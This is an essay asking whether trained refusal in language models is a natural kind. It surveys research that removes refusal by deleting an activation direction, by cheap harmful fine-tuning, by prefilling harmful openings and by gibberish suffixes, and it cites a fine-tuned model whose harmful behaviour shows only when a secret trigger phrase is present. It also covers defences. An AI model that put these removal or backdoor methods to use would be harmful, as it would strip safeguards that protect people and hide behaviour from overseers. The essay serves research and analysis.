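# Does the Ease of Removing Trained Refusal Show That It Is Not a Stable Kind?

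## Refusal training and the idea of a natural kind

In the study of language models, refusal is when a model declines a request that its developer's policy counts as harmful. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations, and nearly all such assistants refuse some requests. Refusal is also easy to remove. Researchers have made a model answer requests it used to decline by deleting a single direction from the model's internal activity, and by training the model a little further. What this shows about refusal depends partly on how developers train models to refuse, and partly on an older philosophical question about which groupings of things are more than convenient labels.

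### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining is the first and by far the longer stage of training. The developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Nobody writes concepts into the model, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that concepts form because they improve its predictions. A model that can distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge is better at predicting text about bridges, and a model never learns a distinction that doesn't improve its predictions.

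A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Post-training, the shorter second stage, makes it an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published policy on how its models should behave, explains that OpenAI fine-tunes them on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

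Models usually learn to refuse during post-training, and developers teach this in two ways. They train the model to predict suitable refusals to harmful requests. They also have a person or another model score the model's own answers against a policy, then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, so every user's conversations run on the same weights.

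What does change from one conversation to the next is the activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text.

### Concepts as directions

At each layer of the network, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers. Read as coordinates, the list picks out a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and in such a space one can speak of directions. Beckmann and Queloz use "furriness" as their example. Write *h* for the list of activations and *v* for a direction of length one. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results,

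*h · v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ,

gives the distance of the point along *v*. If *v* is the furriness direction, a passage about kittens yields a large number and a passage about mortgage rates yields something near zero.

Researchers call the general assumption behind this the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the internal state as a sum, *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ, with one vector for each concept present. If that is right, an experimenter can enlarge or remove one term and leave the others roughly unchanged.

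Beckmann and Queloz recount a 2024 case in which Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across different languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Amplifying a feature that only correlated with talk of the bridge would not have had this effect, so the feature must play some part in producing the answers. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a "refusal to answer" feature among those that researchers have found. In the literature, the term "refusal direction" means a direction in the space of activations along which refused and accepted requests differ on average.

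The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect examples of both in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Among the exceptions, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Results also depend on how the concept is described. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear tests for black and white pieces were 62 to 75 percent accurate, while tests for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. Someone who had tried only the first description might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. Lee and colleagues also warn that support for the hypothesis in one model does not guarantee it in another with different training data or design.

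Directions also overlap, because a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz explain that, as a result, activating one feature slightly activates others. Deleting a direction may therefore also affect concepts other than the one it is named after.

The name "the refusal direction" is somewhat ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the model, from its content, which is what it represents. The refusal direction is a vehicle. Its content might be that the request is harmful, that an apology comes next, or some mixture of these, and we can't tell which from the name. The difference matters because a model may learn to represent harmfulness and upcoming apologies at different stages of training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey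 of theory about language models, describes work on pretraining checkpoints in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early on. This makes it plausible that a model can distinguish harmful requests before it is trained to refuse them, though it is not quite evidence about harmful requests.

### A boundary that people drew

People at the company decide which requests a model should refuse and write their decisions down. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* rules out a precise recipe for methamphetamine in every context, even historical or informational ones, but permits a general overview of the drug. It also says the assistant should give out the Toronto mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. The two numbers are treated differently because of what people expect to keep private, not because of anything in the digits themselves.

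Parts of the boundary are openly provisional. The same document barred erotica outside certain contexts, while OpenAI noted that it was exploring how to allow it for adults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends written rules by arguing that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values. People therefore need something definite to argue over, including what content a model should refuse. Anthropic gives its own document, *Claude's Constitution*, a crucial role in training.

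Developers also change their minds about what should happen at the boundary. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* announced a move from training built around refusal to training that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a hobbyist or from someone building explosives. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the whole policy around five values. This may have moved the boundary less than it suggests, since the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

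So people drew the boundary before any model had it. A trained model may end up with a different boundary, and OpenAI gives several reasons why. Training can lag behind the policy or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in a new situation. The requests that a policy marks for refusal are therefore a different grouping from the requests that a given model refuses. The first grouping is a convention, which is clear without an experiment. The question about kinds is interesting only for the second grouping and whatever inside the model produces it.

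### What makes a grouping a natural kind

A natural kind is a grouping whose members share properties reliably enough to support inference and explanation. Gold is the usual example. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out, anyone who knows that a ring is gold can predict that it will resist most acids and dissolve in mercury at room temperature. Similarly, a vet knows roughly where a dog's heart is without having met that particular dog. The things within three meters of a desk, such as a lamp, a mug, a cat and part of a wall, are not a natural kind, because learning that the mug is ceramic tells you nothing about the cat.

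Some groupings between these extremes are useful without being natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives "cars manufactured in Germany" and "culinary vegetables" as examples. They are not arbitrary, but they reflect human interests. Refusal seems at first to be this sort of grouping, because it follows a written policy.

Philosophers call a concept projectible if what is true of examined cases gives good reason to expect the same of unexamined ones. Nelson Goodman showed that projectibility is harder to explain than it seems. His invented word "grue", in one version, applies to things observed before 2050 that are green and to things observed after 2050 that are blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence appears to support two conflicting predictions about emeralds after 2050. Yet everyone accepts the first and rejects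 the second. W. V. O. Quine's answer was that "green" is projectible because it refers to a kind, though he relied on an obscure notion of similarity. Goodman's own answer was only that people have used "green" often and successfully. We can ask whether refusal is projectible without settling their dispute, by testing whether a fact about the refusals someone has studied is a good guide to those nobody has studied yet.

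The word "natural" in "natural kind" describes the grouping, and its members need not occur in nature. Vitamin C made in a laboratory is still vitamin C. The answer is less clear when every instance is artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether bismuth germanate, a wholly synthetic compound that physicists use in particle detectors, is a natural kind. Trained refusal is also wholly artificial, which makes it a contested case, close to what philosophers call artifact kinds (groupings of things made on purpose), but does not rule it out as a natural kind.

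Essentialism, a stricter tradition, holds that all members of a kind share a property that nothing else has, as all gold atoms have 79 protons. Biological species don't meet this standard because evolution can change almost any trait, so many philosophers instead define kinds by clusters of properties that tend to occur together, none of which is required for membership. A three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog. Richard Boyd, who developed the best-known version, added that some mechanism must cause the properties to keep occurring together. Matthew Slater dropped that condition and required only that the cluster be stable enough for some of its properties to make the others probable. A long-standing objection to all such views, which also appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nearly any grouping could count as a kind, because there is no rule for how many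 properties must cluster or how tightly. A fair test of refusal should therefore name the properties before looking at the evidence.

### The refusal cluster

Five properties are enough here, and one example from the *Model Spec* can illustrate them all. A user asks for the mayor of Toronto's phone number, receives her office number, and replies that he meant her personal cell phone number.

- Recognizing harm: the model registers this as a request for private information, and so processes it differently from the request for the office number.
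- Declining: the model does not give the number.
- The wording of the refusal: the sample answer in the *Model Spec* apologizes, says that the assistant cannot provide personal numbers, and offers the public office's details again.
- Carrying over to new phrasings and languages: the user gets the same result if he asks in French, or says that he is planning a surprise party and needs a number she will pick up on a Sunday.
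- Holding to the end of the answer: having apologized, the model does not go on to supply the number two paragraphs later.

Researchers do not always measure the same items on this list. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the drawbacks of safety training across languages, uses a model to sort answers into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. The sample answer in the mayor's case would count as an indirect refusal, because it declines and then suggests an alternative. This kind of sorting records whether an answer declines and something about its wording, but it cannot show whether the answering model recognized any harm.

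Any of the five could occur without the rest. A model might recognize that the number is private and still give it out, apologize and then comply, or refuse in English and answer in French. It might also decline to give out the office number, which the *Model Spec* counts as a violation, when there is no harm to recognize. The five form a cluster only to the extent that the presence of some makes the others likely. The list is reconstructed from how developers describe refusals and how researchers score them. None of the works above offers it as a definition, and a different choice of properties might well lead to a different conclusion.

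### The question and three answers

One view is that the ease of removing refusal shows that it is not a stable kind, because if such a small intervention disperses the cluster, nothing was holding it together in the way a natural kind requires. A second is that the ease reflects only how developers installed refusal, late and superficially, in a model that pretraining had already formed, so a more thorough installation might have lasted. A third is that removability is the wrong test, because how easily something can be destroyed in one individual has no bearing on whether it belongs to a kind. Few authors have argued about refusal in these terms, so much of the case for each view has to be assembled from premises published for other purposes.

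Whether refusal is a kind matters in practice because kinds are projectible, meaning that findings about some members can be extended to others. A chemist does not test every gold bar for its reaction to mercury. If refusal is a kind, a researcher who learns how it works or fails in one model can expect much the same in models she has not examined, including those with private weights. If it is only a label for whatever a policy required, she has to investigate each new model from the beginning.

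## How refusal has been removed and what was measured

Researchers have stopped models from refusing by changing their activations, their weights, or the opening words of their answers. They mostly measured whether the model declined and whether its answer contained harmful material. They examined recognition of harm only in side experiments. The main tests used English requests, so they provide little evidence about other languages.

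### Deleting one direction

When a model's weights are public, anyone can read and change its activations while it runs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 chat models of up to 72 billion weights from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction, and they deleted the part of the activations that lay along it.

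Suppose a toy model had activations of only two numbers, and its refusal direction were *v* = (1, 0). A harmful request produces *h* = (3, 4). Deletion subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

*h′* = *h* − (*h · v*)*v* = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

The 4 is unchanged, and so is anything it encodes, such as the topic of the request. A harmless request at (0.2, 4) barely moves, but it also ends up at (0, 4), so the rest of the network processes the two requests identically. In a real model, the list has thousands of entries and the direction doesn't line up with any single one, but the arithmetic is the same. Arditi and colleagues also showed that an equivalent edit to the weights makes the change permanent.

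They tested each model on 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including harassment, malware and privacy, and scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classifies as safe. In Llama 3 8B, deletion lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Both scores fell in the other models too.

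The two scores don't always agree. At least 14 percent of the edited model's answers neither used a refusal phrase nor contained anything that Llama Guard 2 counted as harmful. Asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B wrote that it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. An edited Gemma 7B, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, described something closer to a bath bomb. The opposite mismatch occurred when an edited Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help with illegal activities and then outlined how to carry one out.

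Arditi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. When they added the direction to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, models refused requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous, and present continuous verbs because listing them would be illegal and unethical. So the direction can produce refusals as well as being necessary for them. The excuses suggest that it represents something like harm, and not just that an apology is coming. But a model that has only learned to refuse with such excuses might give them for any refusal.

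The refusal direction is also involved in an attack that people found by other means. Adding a certain string of gibberish to a harmful request makes Qwen 1.8B comply, and it also lowers the activations along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. This is some evidence that the direction matters in ordinary use, when nobody is editing activations, though the researchers tested only one string on one model.

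### What the direction is a direction of

The direction depends on which sets of instructions the researchers chose to compare. If they had compared requests for private phone numbers with requests for public ones, they would also have found some average difference, whether or not it controlled anything. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions in the comparison they did make, so it can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" only a functional description.

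The researchers also chose the direction for its effects. Their method produces many candidates per model, and they kept the one that best turned refusal off and on with the least effect on other behavior. They ran the final tests on separate instructions, so the effect is real. But a search like this tends to find an effective direction if one exists, and it can't show that there is only one. Other researchers have since reported several in a single model.

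In a side experiment, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base model, which had only been pretrained. Base models don't refuse, but their activations still lay strongly along the direction for harmful instructions and weakly for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that safety training uses a representation that pretraining had already produced. If so, the model could recognize harm, at least in a thin sense, before it learned to refuse.

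### What deletion spares

To check whether removing refusal damaged the models, Arditi and colleagues gave the original and edited versions the same standard tests. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 91.2 before and 90.8 after. Most of the other models changed about as little. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K.

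Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, however, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version called it "the eternal question" and suggested reasons for a cover-up. OpenAI and Meta would not define correcting a user's conspiracy theory as refusal, but the deletion weakened that too. The researchers think this makes sense because the test covers topics, such as misinformation and stereotypes, that are close to what models refuse.

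Some parts of the refusal cluster also survived. The edited Llama 3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked for that sentence, so the deletion had not blocked the words. When given five requests and asked which it should accept, it sorted them exactly as the original model did, but its reasons had become odd. It rejected a request about making a Molotov cocktail, giving as its reason that the question was factual and did not call for a creative response. This is a single example, but the edited model still seems to recognize which requests are out of bounds and no longer connects that to declining them.

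Deletion also worked less well in some models than the first results suggest. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation, and Llama 2's default one includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9 percent of the time without its system prompt and 22.6 percent with it. For Llama 2 70B the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B, even when the researchers used Llama 2's text. So the edited Llama 2 models could still refuse when the system prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful content, and this ability did not depend entirely on the deleted direction.

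### Zero is not the same as absent

Deletion sets the component along the refusal direction to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that zero need not mean that refusal is absent, much as zero degrees Fahrenheit does not mean an absence of heat. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Suppose that in a second toy model harmful requests average 8 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average 5. Deletion moves a harmful request from (8, 4) to (0, 4), where no normal request lies. The affine correction uses the harmless average as the constant and moves the request to (5, 4), where harmless requests usually lie.

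In many models the difference is harmless because the ordinary level is close enough to zero. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is recurrent, unlike most current language models, plain deletion produced strings of digits and word fragments. With the correction, it wrote coherent text and complied with harmful requests. Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, and even the corrected method did not control refusal perfectly. They suggest that the directions may be flawed, or that deletion along a line may not erase all the relevant information.

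A low refusal score can mean that the model has stopped working. A model that outputs only digits uses no refusal phrases, so a method that only counts those phrases would record a complete removal of refusal. Arditi and colleagues' benchmark results rule out such a failure in their own models. Claims about refusal in other models need a similar check before they can show that anything specific to refusal was removed.

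### A little further training

Fine-tuning removes refusal without anyone looking inside the model. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can use it even on models whose weights are private. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through such a service, along with Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

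Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost under 20 cents and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Ten examples raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3 to 50.0 percent. A hundred examples raised the rates to 91.8 and 80.0 percent, so ten were enough to produce nearly all of the increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues contrast this with the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training, and infer that safety training changes a model only relatively superficially.

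None of the training examples appeared in the test, so ten examples changed the answers to hundreds of other requests, on topics such as malware, fraud and harassment. If a model had learned to refuse each category separately, ten examples would probably not have undone them all, so the refusals probably share some cause. Even ten conversations with nothing harmful in them, which trained the model to take on an obedient character, raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 87.3 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 percent in Llama 2.

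The effect can also be hidden. In another of their experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 4.2 percent of the test instructions, so it would have looked nearly normal. When the same instructions included a secret phrase from its training, the rate was 63.3 percent. Good results on an ordinary test are therefore weak evidence that refusal is intact.

Ordinary data had a smaller effect. When Qi and colleagues trained both models on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions with answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others in both models and with every harmless dataset they examined, so whatever the categories share does not protect them equally. Qi and colleagues could not say whether the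 difference came from gaps in the safety training or from the mix of topics in pretraining.

Later studies suggest that how much training on harmless data weakens refusal depends heavily on the model and the data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama 2 on summaries of dialogues, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. Training the same model on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3 percent. Gemma 1.1 7B's rate hardly changed with either dataset. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, and its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 7 to 8 percent. The claim that any further training erodes refusal is too strong, at least for narrow tasks like these.

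The 2023 result for harmful data has held up. When Wang and colleagues made 10 percent of the training examples harmful, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about 95 percent, regardless of which of three ordinary tasks made up the rest. The rates for two Llama models and a Gemma model were between 77 and 87 percent. But 10 percent meant 500 examples, and none of the models had more than 9 billion weights, so the experiment does not show whether ten examples would still be enough for a newer model or how a much larger one would respond.

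Comparing percentages across these studies is also risky because they judged answers differently. The 2023 study used GPT-4 as its judge and counted only the worst grade, while Wang and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, compared several such judges on the same answers and found only moderate agreement. Differences between judges could not explain a jump from 7 to 95 percent, but they might explain a difference between, say, 16 and 24 percent in two separate studies.

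### The first few words

Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, which would explain why so little further training can undo it. They call this shallow safety alignment. Safety-trained models do usually open their refusals with the same few words. On the 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

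To find where the training had its effect, Qi and colleagues gave an aligned model and its base model the same harmful request, together with the same harmful answer up to some point. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token. Write *p*(*w*) for the aligned model's probability for token *w* and *q*(*w*) for the base model's. The per-token divergence, known in statistics as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

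*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) ln[*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the aligned model favors tokens that the base model considered unlikely.

As a small example, suppose an answer can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with "Sure". The aligned model gives these probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model gives 0.10 and 0.90. Then

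*D* = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90) ≈ 2.24 − 0.08 = 2.16.

Now suppose that a harmful answer is already twenty tokens long and can either break off or carry on. The aligned model gives these 0.12 and 0.88, and the base model 0.10 and 0.90. Then

*D* = 0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0219 − 0.0198 = 0.0021,

about a thousand times less. The numbers are invented, but the measurements had this general shape. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than further on.

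Training that mainly changes how answers begin is enough to make a model look safe. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If training cuts the first from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8, the product falls from 0.72 to 0.0008. A tester who asks harmful questions will then almost never see a harmful answer, but the model is as likely as before to finish one once it has begun.

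According to Qi and colleagues, the two usual ways of teaching refusal both mainly affect the opening of an answer. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because people don't naturally give half a harmful answer and then refuse. When training instead scores a model's own answers, the model soon learns to open with a refusal. It then rarely begins a harmful answer, so training has almost no harmful text to penalize later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* attributes the same concentration to next-token prediction, which tends to continue an answer the way it began.

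Base models provide further evidence, because they too tend to continue a refusal once it has started. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words "I cannot" to the base version of Llama 2, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 16.4 percent. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1 percent, and the rate for the base version of Gemma fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Nobody had trained either model to refuse. So once an answer has started as a refusal, the tendency to keep refusing to the end, which is the last property in the refusal cluster, comes mostly from pretraining.

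The reverse test supplies an aligned model with the opening of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with its weights unchanged from Meta's release, went on to give a harmful answer 42.1 percent of the time after five tokens of such an opening and 57.0 percent of the time after forty. This supports the shallow account, but about 43 percent of answers were still not harmful after forty tokens, so the shallowness is a matter of degree.

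Models seem to keep recognizing harm further into an answer than they keep refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment (2025)* describes tests of whether a model's activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones as it writes them. The distinction was faint at the ordinary words of an answer but clear when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it became clearer the further the answer had gone. So a model well into a harmful answer can still carry information that the answer is harmful, even though this doesn't stop it from continuing.

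Fine-tuning also acts mostly on the opening of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 76.4 percent after four weight updates and to 87.9 percent after six. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning had little to undo.

How the opening of an answer relates to the refusal direction is less clear. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that how strongly a model's activations lie along the direction does not predict how hard the model is to divert in the middle of an answer, and that a few inserted tokens can divert it at any point. On that evidence, shallowness at the opening is one case of a more general weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), the preprint of the 2025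 paper, also allows that the depth of safety training may have dimensions other than position in the answer.

### Two remedies and what followed

If safety training is shallow because of the examples it uses, different examples should make it deeper. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples, many of which began as harmful answers and then switched to refusals, along with ordinary material to preserve its other abilities. This raised the per-token divergence at later tokens in harmful answers. When the answer began with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and with forty it fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. Under an attack that appends gibberish to the request, the rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent. Scores on general tests changed little, for example from 46.3 to 46.6 on MMLU. The deeper training did not make refusal durable,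 because harmful fine-tuning could still remove it.

The second remedy, for fine-tuning, penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and leaves later tokens much freer. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples gave a rate of 88.9 percent without the penalty and 4.6 percent with it. For Gemma the figures were 81.6 and 1.9 percent. On ordinary tasks, Llama 2 learned to summarize dialogues almost as well with the penalty as without it, but its accuracy after training on school mathematics was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7. The remedy works only if whoever does the training applies the penalty. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose it on customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

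This second remedy looked weaker in a later study. When Wang and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10 percent harmful data, the rate on HarmBench was between 45.5 and 80.0 percent, depending on the task. On Llama 3.1 8B it was 78.5 percent, compared with 87.0 percent without protection. The models, the mix of data and the judge all differed from those in the original experiment, so it is hard to say which of these explains the weaker result.

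Wang and colleagues propose protecting particular tokens rather than particular positions. They compared an aligned Qwen model with its base model and found the 50 tokens whose probability on harmful requests rose most after safety training. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. Making these 50 tokens more likely in the base model cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while forbidding them raised it only to 41.5 percent. Doing the same with random tokens made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues take this to show that safety depends strongly on a small set of tokens. The drop to 0.5 percent supports this better than the rise to 41.5 percent, since most answers were still not harmful when the tokens were forbidden. But the drop may be a flawed measure, because a jumble of "I cannot" and "assistant" would count as safe.

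PACT penalizes loss of confidence in these tokens during fine-tuning. With 10 percent harmful data, it kept the HarmBench rate for Qwen between 13.5 and 29.5 percent, compared with about 95 percent after unprotected training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate with PACT was zero. These results suggest that much of what fine-tuning removes is the tendency to produce certain words at the right moment.

Other researchers have changed the safety training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment (2026)* compares staged training with standard training in three models, using a measure of how strongly training lowers the probability of tokens in unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, this measure averaged 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The shallowness of refusal is therefore at least partly a result of how developers have usually trained it, and different training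 can reduce that shallowness while still teaching models to refuse.

Ma and colleagues accept that the opening of an answer decides the rest, so they train a model to begin every answer with a short assessment of what the user wants and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. The training is meant to counter attacks spread over a long conversation, in which each message looks innocent and nobody changes the weights. Averaged over five tests of such attacks, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 59.9 percent of the time, and their best version of it did so 92.9 percent of the time. The effect of the training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. The training also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused on one test from 10.0 to 21.6 percent.

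None of these results settles how deep safety training would have to go. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the 2025 paper, says deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

| Finding | What it changes | What it costs | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one direction removes most refusals (Arditi and colleagues) | Activations, or weights through an equivalent edit | Under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights; 1.0 to 5.9 points on TruthfulQA and usually little on other tests | Private models; languages other than English; whether the direction represents harm, refusing or both |
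| A few harmful examples remove most refusals (Qi and colleagues, 2023) | Weights | Under $0.20 for ten examples with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Whether the model still recognizes harm; whether ten examples suffice for newer and larger models |
| Safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens (Qi and colleagues, 2025) | Context, when someone else supplies the opening of the answer | No training, but control over how the answer begins | Kinds of depth other than position; larger models than the 7-billion-weight ones in the main tests |

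## The case that easy removal shows refusal is not a kind

It takes very little to stop a model refusing. To conclude from this that refusal is not a kind, one needs a theory of what holds a kind together, and the obvious candidate is Richard Boyd's. Nobody appears to have published this argument, though most of its parts are in print.

### Why Boyd wanted mechanisms

If a roulette wheel that you know is fair lands on red fifty times in a row, you still have no reason to expect red on the next spin. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, takes this example from Christopher Peacocke to explain why many philosophers think a kind requires more than properties that have occurred together, since the pattern may not continue if nothing is responsible for it.

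Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, defines a homeostatic property cluster kind by a set of properties that often occur together and by the mechanisms that "bring about their co-occurrence". In an earlier formulation from 1988, which de Canson quotes in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, the presence of some properties may favor the presence of the others, underlying mechanisms may tend to maintain the properties, or both.

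Boyd's main example is biological species. Tigers tend to have stripes, large canine teeth and solitary habits. In a 1999 list that Slater quotes, Boyd names several causes of such clusters. One is gene exchange. Tigers get their genes from other tigers and hardly ever from lions, so stripes stay common in one population and rare in the other. Another is shared selection, since a tiger that prey can easily see will probably catch less and raise fewer cubs. Development also limits which combinations of traits an embryo can grow into. Boyd doesn't think these causes should work perfectly. When one species is splitting into two, some populations don't clearly belong to either, and a definition that forced a decision would misdescribe them.

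Boyd allows that things people had a hand in making can be kinds. He expects the definition of "gene" to have few conventional features and that of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York falls in between, because it involves consent, which psychologists can study, but also a properly ordained member of the clergy, which is mostly a matter of what the law happens to say. Refusal seems more like marriage than like a fish fork. A company's policy decides what a model ought to refuse, but on Boyd's account this leaves open whether causes make the properties of the model's actual refusals occur together.

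Boyd's mechanisms for species act on whole populations, while the removal experiments were done on individual models. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) applies his account to general intelligence in AI systems, not to refusal, and allows for mechanisms at both levels. On its account, reasoning, memory and perception stay together within one person because of how a brain develops and works, and across people because of things like schooling. For AI systems, it focuses on the individual system and treats the population as background, and anyone arguing from removal has to do the same.

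### The argument

With Boyd's account in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. The properties of a natural kind occur together because some mechanism maintains them.
2. A mechanism of this sort would resist small disturbances to the cluster, or repair the damage.
3. Refusal gives way to small disturbances and does not come back.
4. Therefore no such mechanism maintains refusal, and refusal is not a natural kind.

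The opening premise is Boyd's view as most philosophers read him. But *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) points out that by 1999 he accepted that some clusters hold together without a homeostatic mechanism. *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025) supports the claim about repair. On their reading, if a homeostatic mechanism connects three properties and one goes missing, the missing property will probably reappear, as long as nothing major has disturbed the system.

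The argument is strongest when it rests on removal being easy, selective and lasting together. Ease alone proves little, since a single match can burn down a library. Selectivity matters because a model that outputs only digits has also stopped refusing, but it has lost its other abilities too. The change also has to last, because a self-maintaining thing may well give way briefly and then recover. A slightly cooled cat, for example, shivers until it is warm again. Permanently stopping it from regulating its temperature would take something drastic, and the cat would lose much more than its temperature control. Refusal seems quite different. Removing it took very little effort, other abilities mostly survived, and an edit to the weights makes the change permanent.

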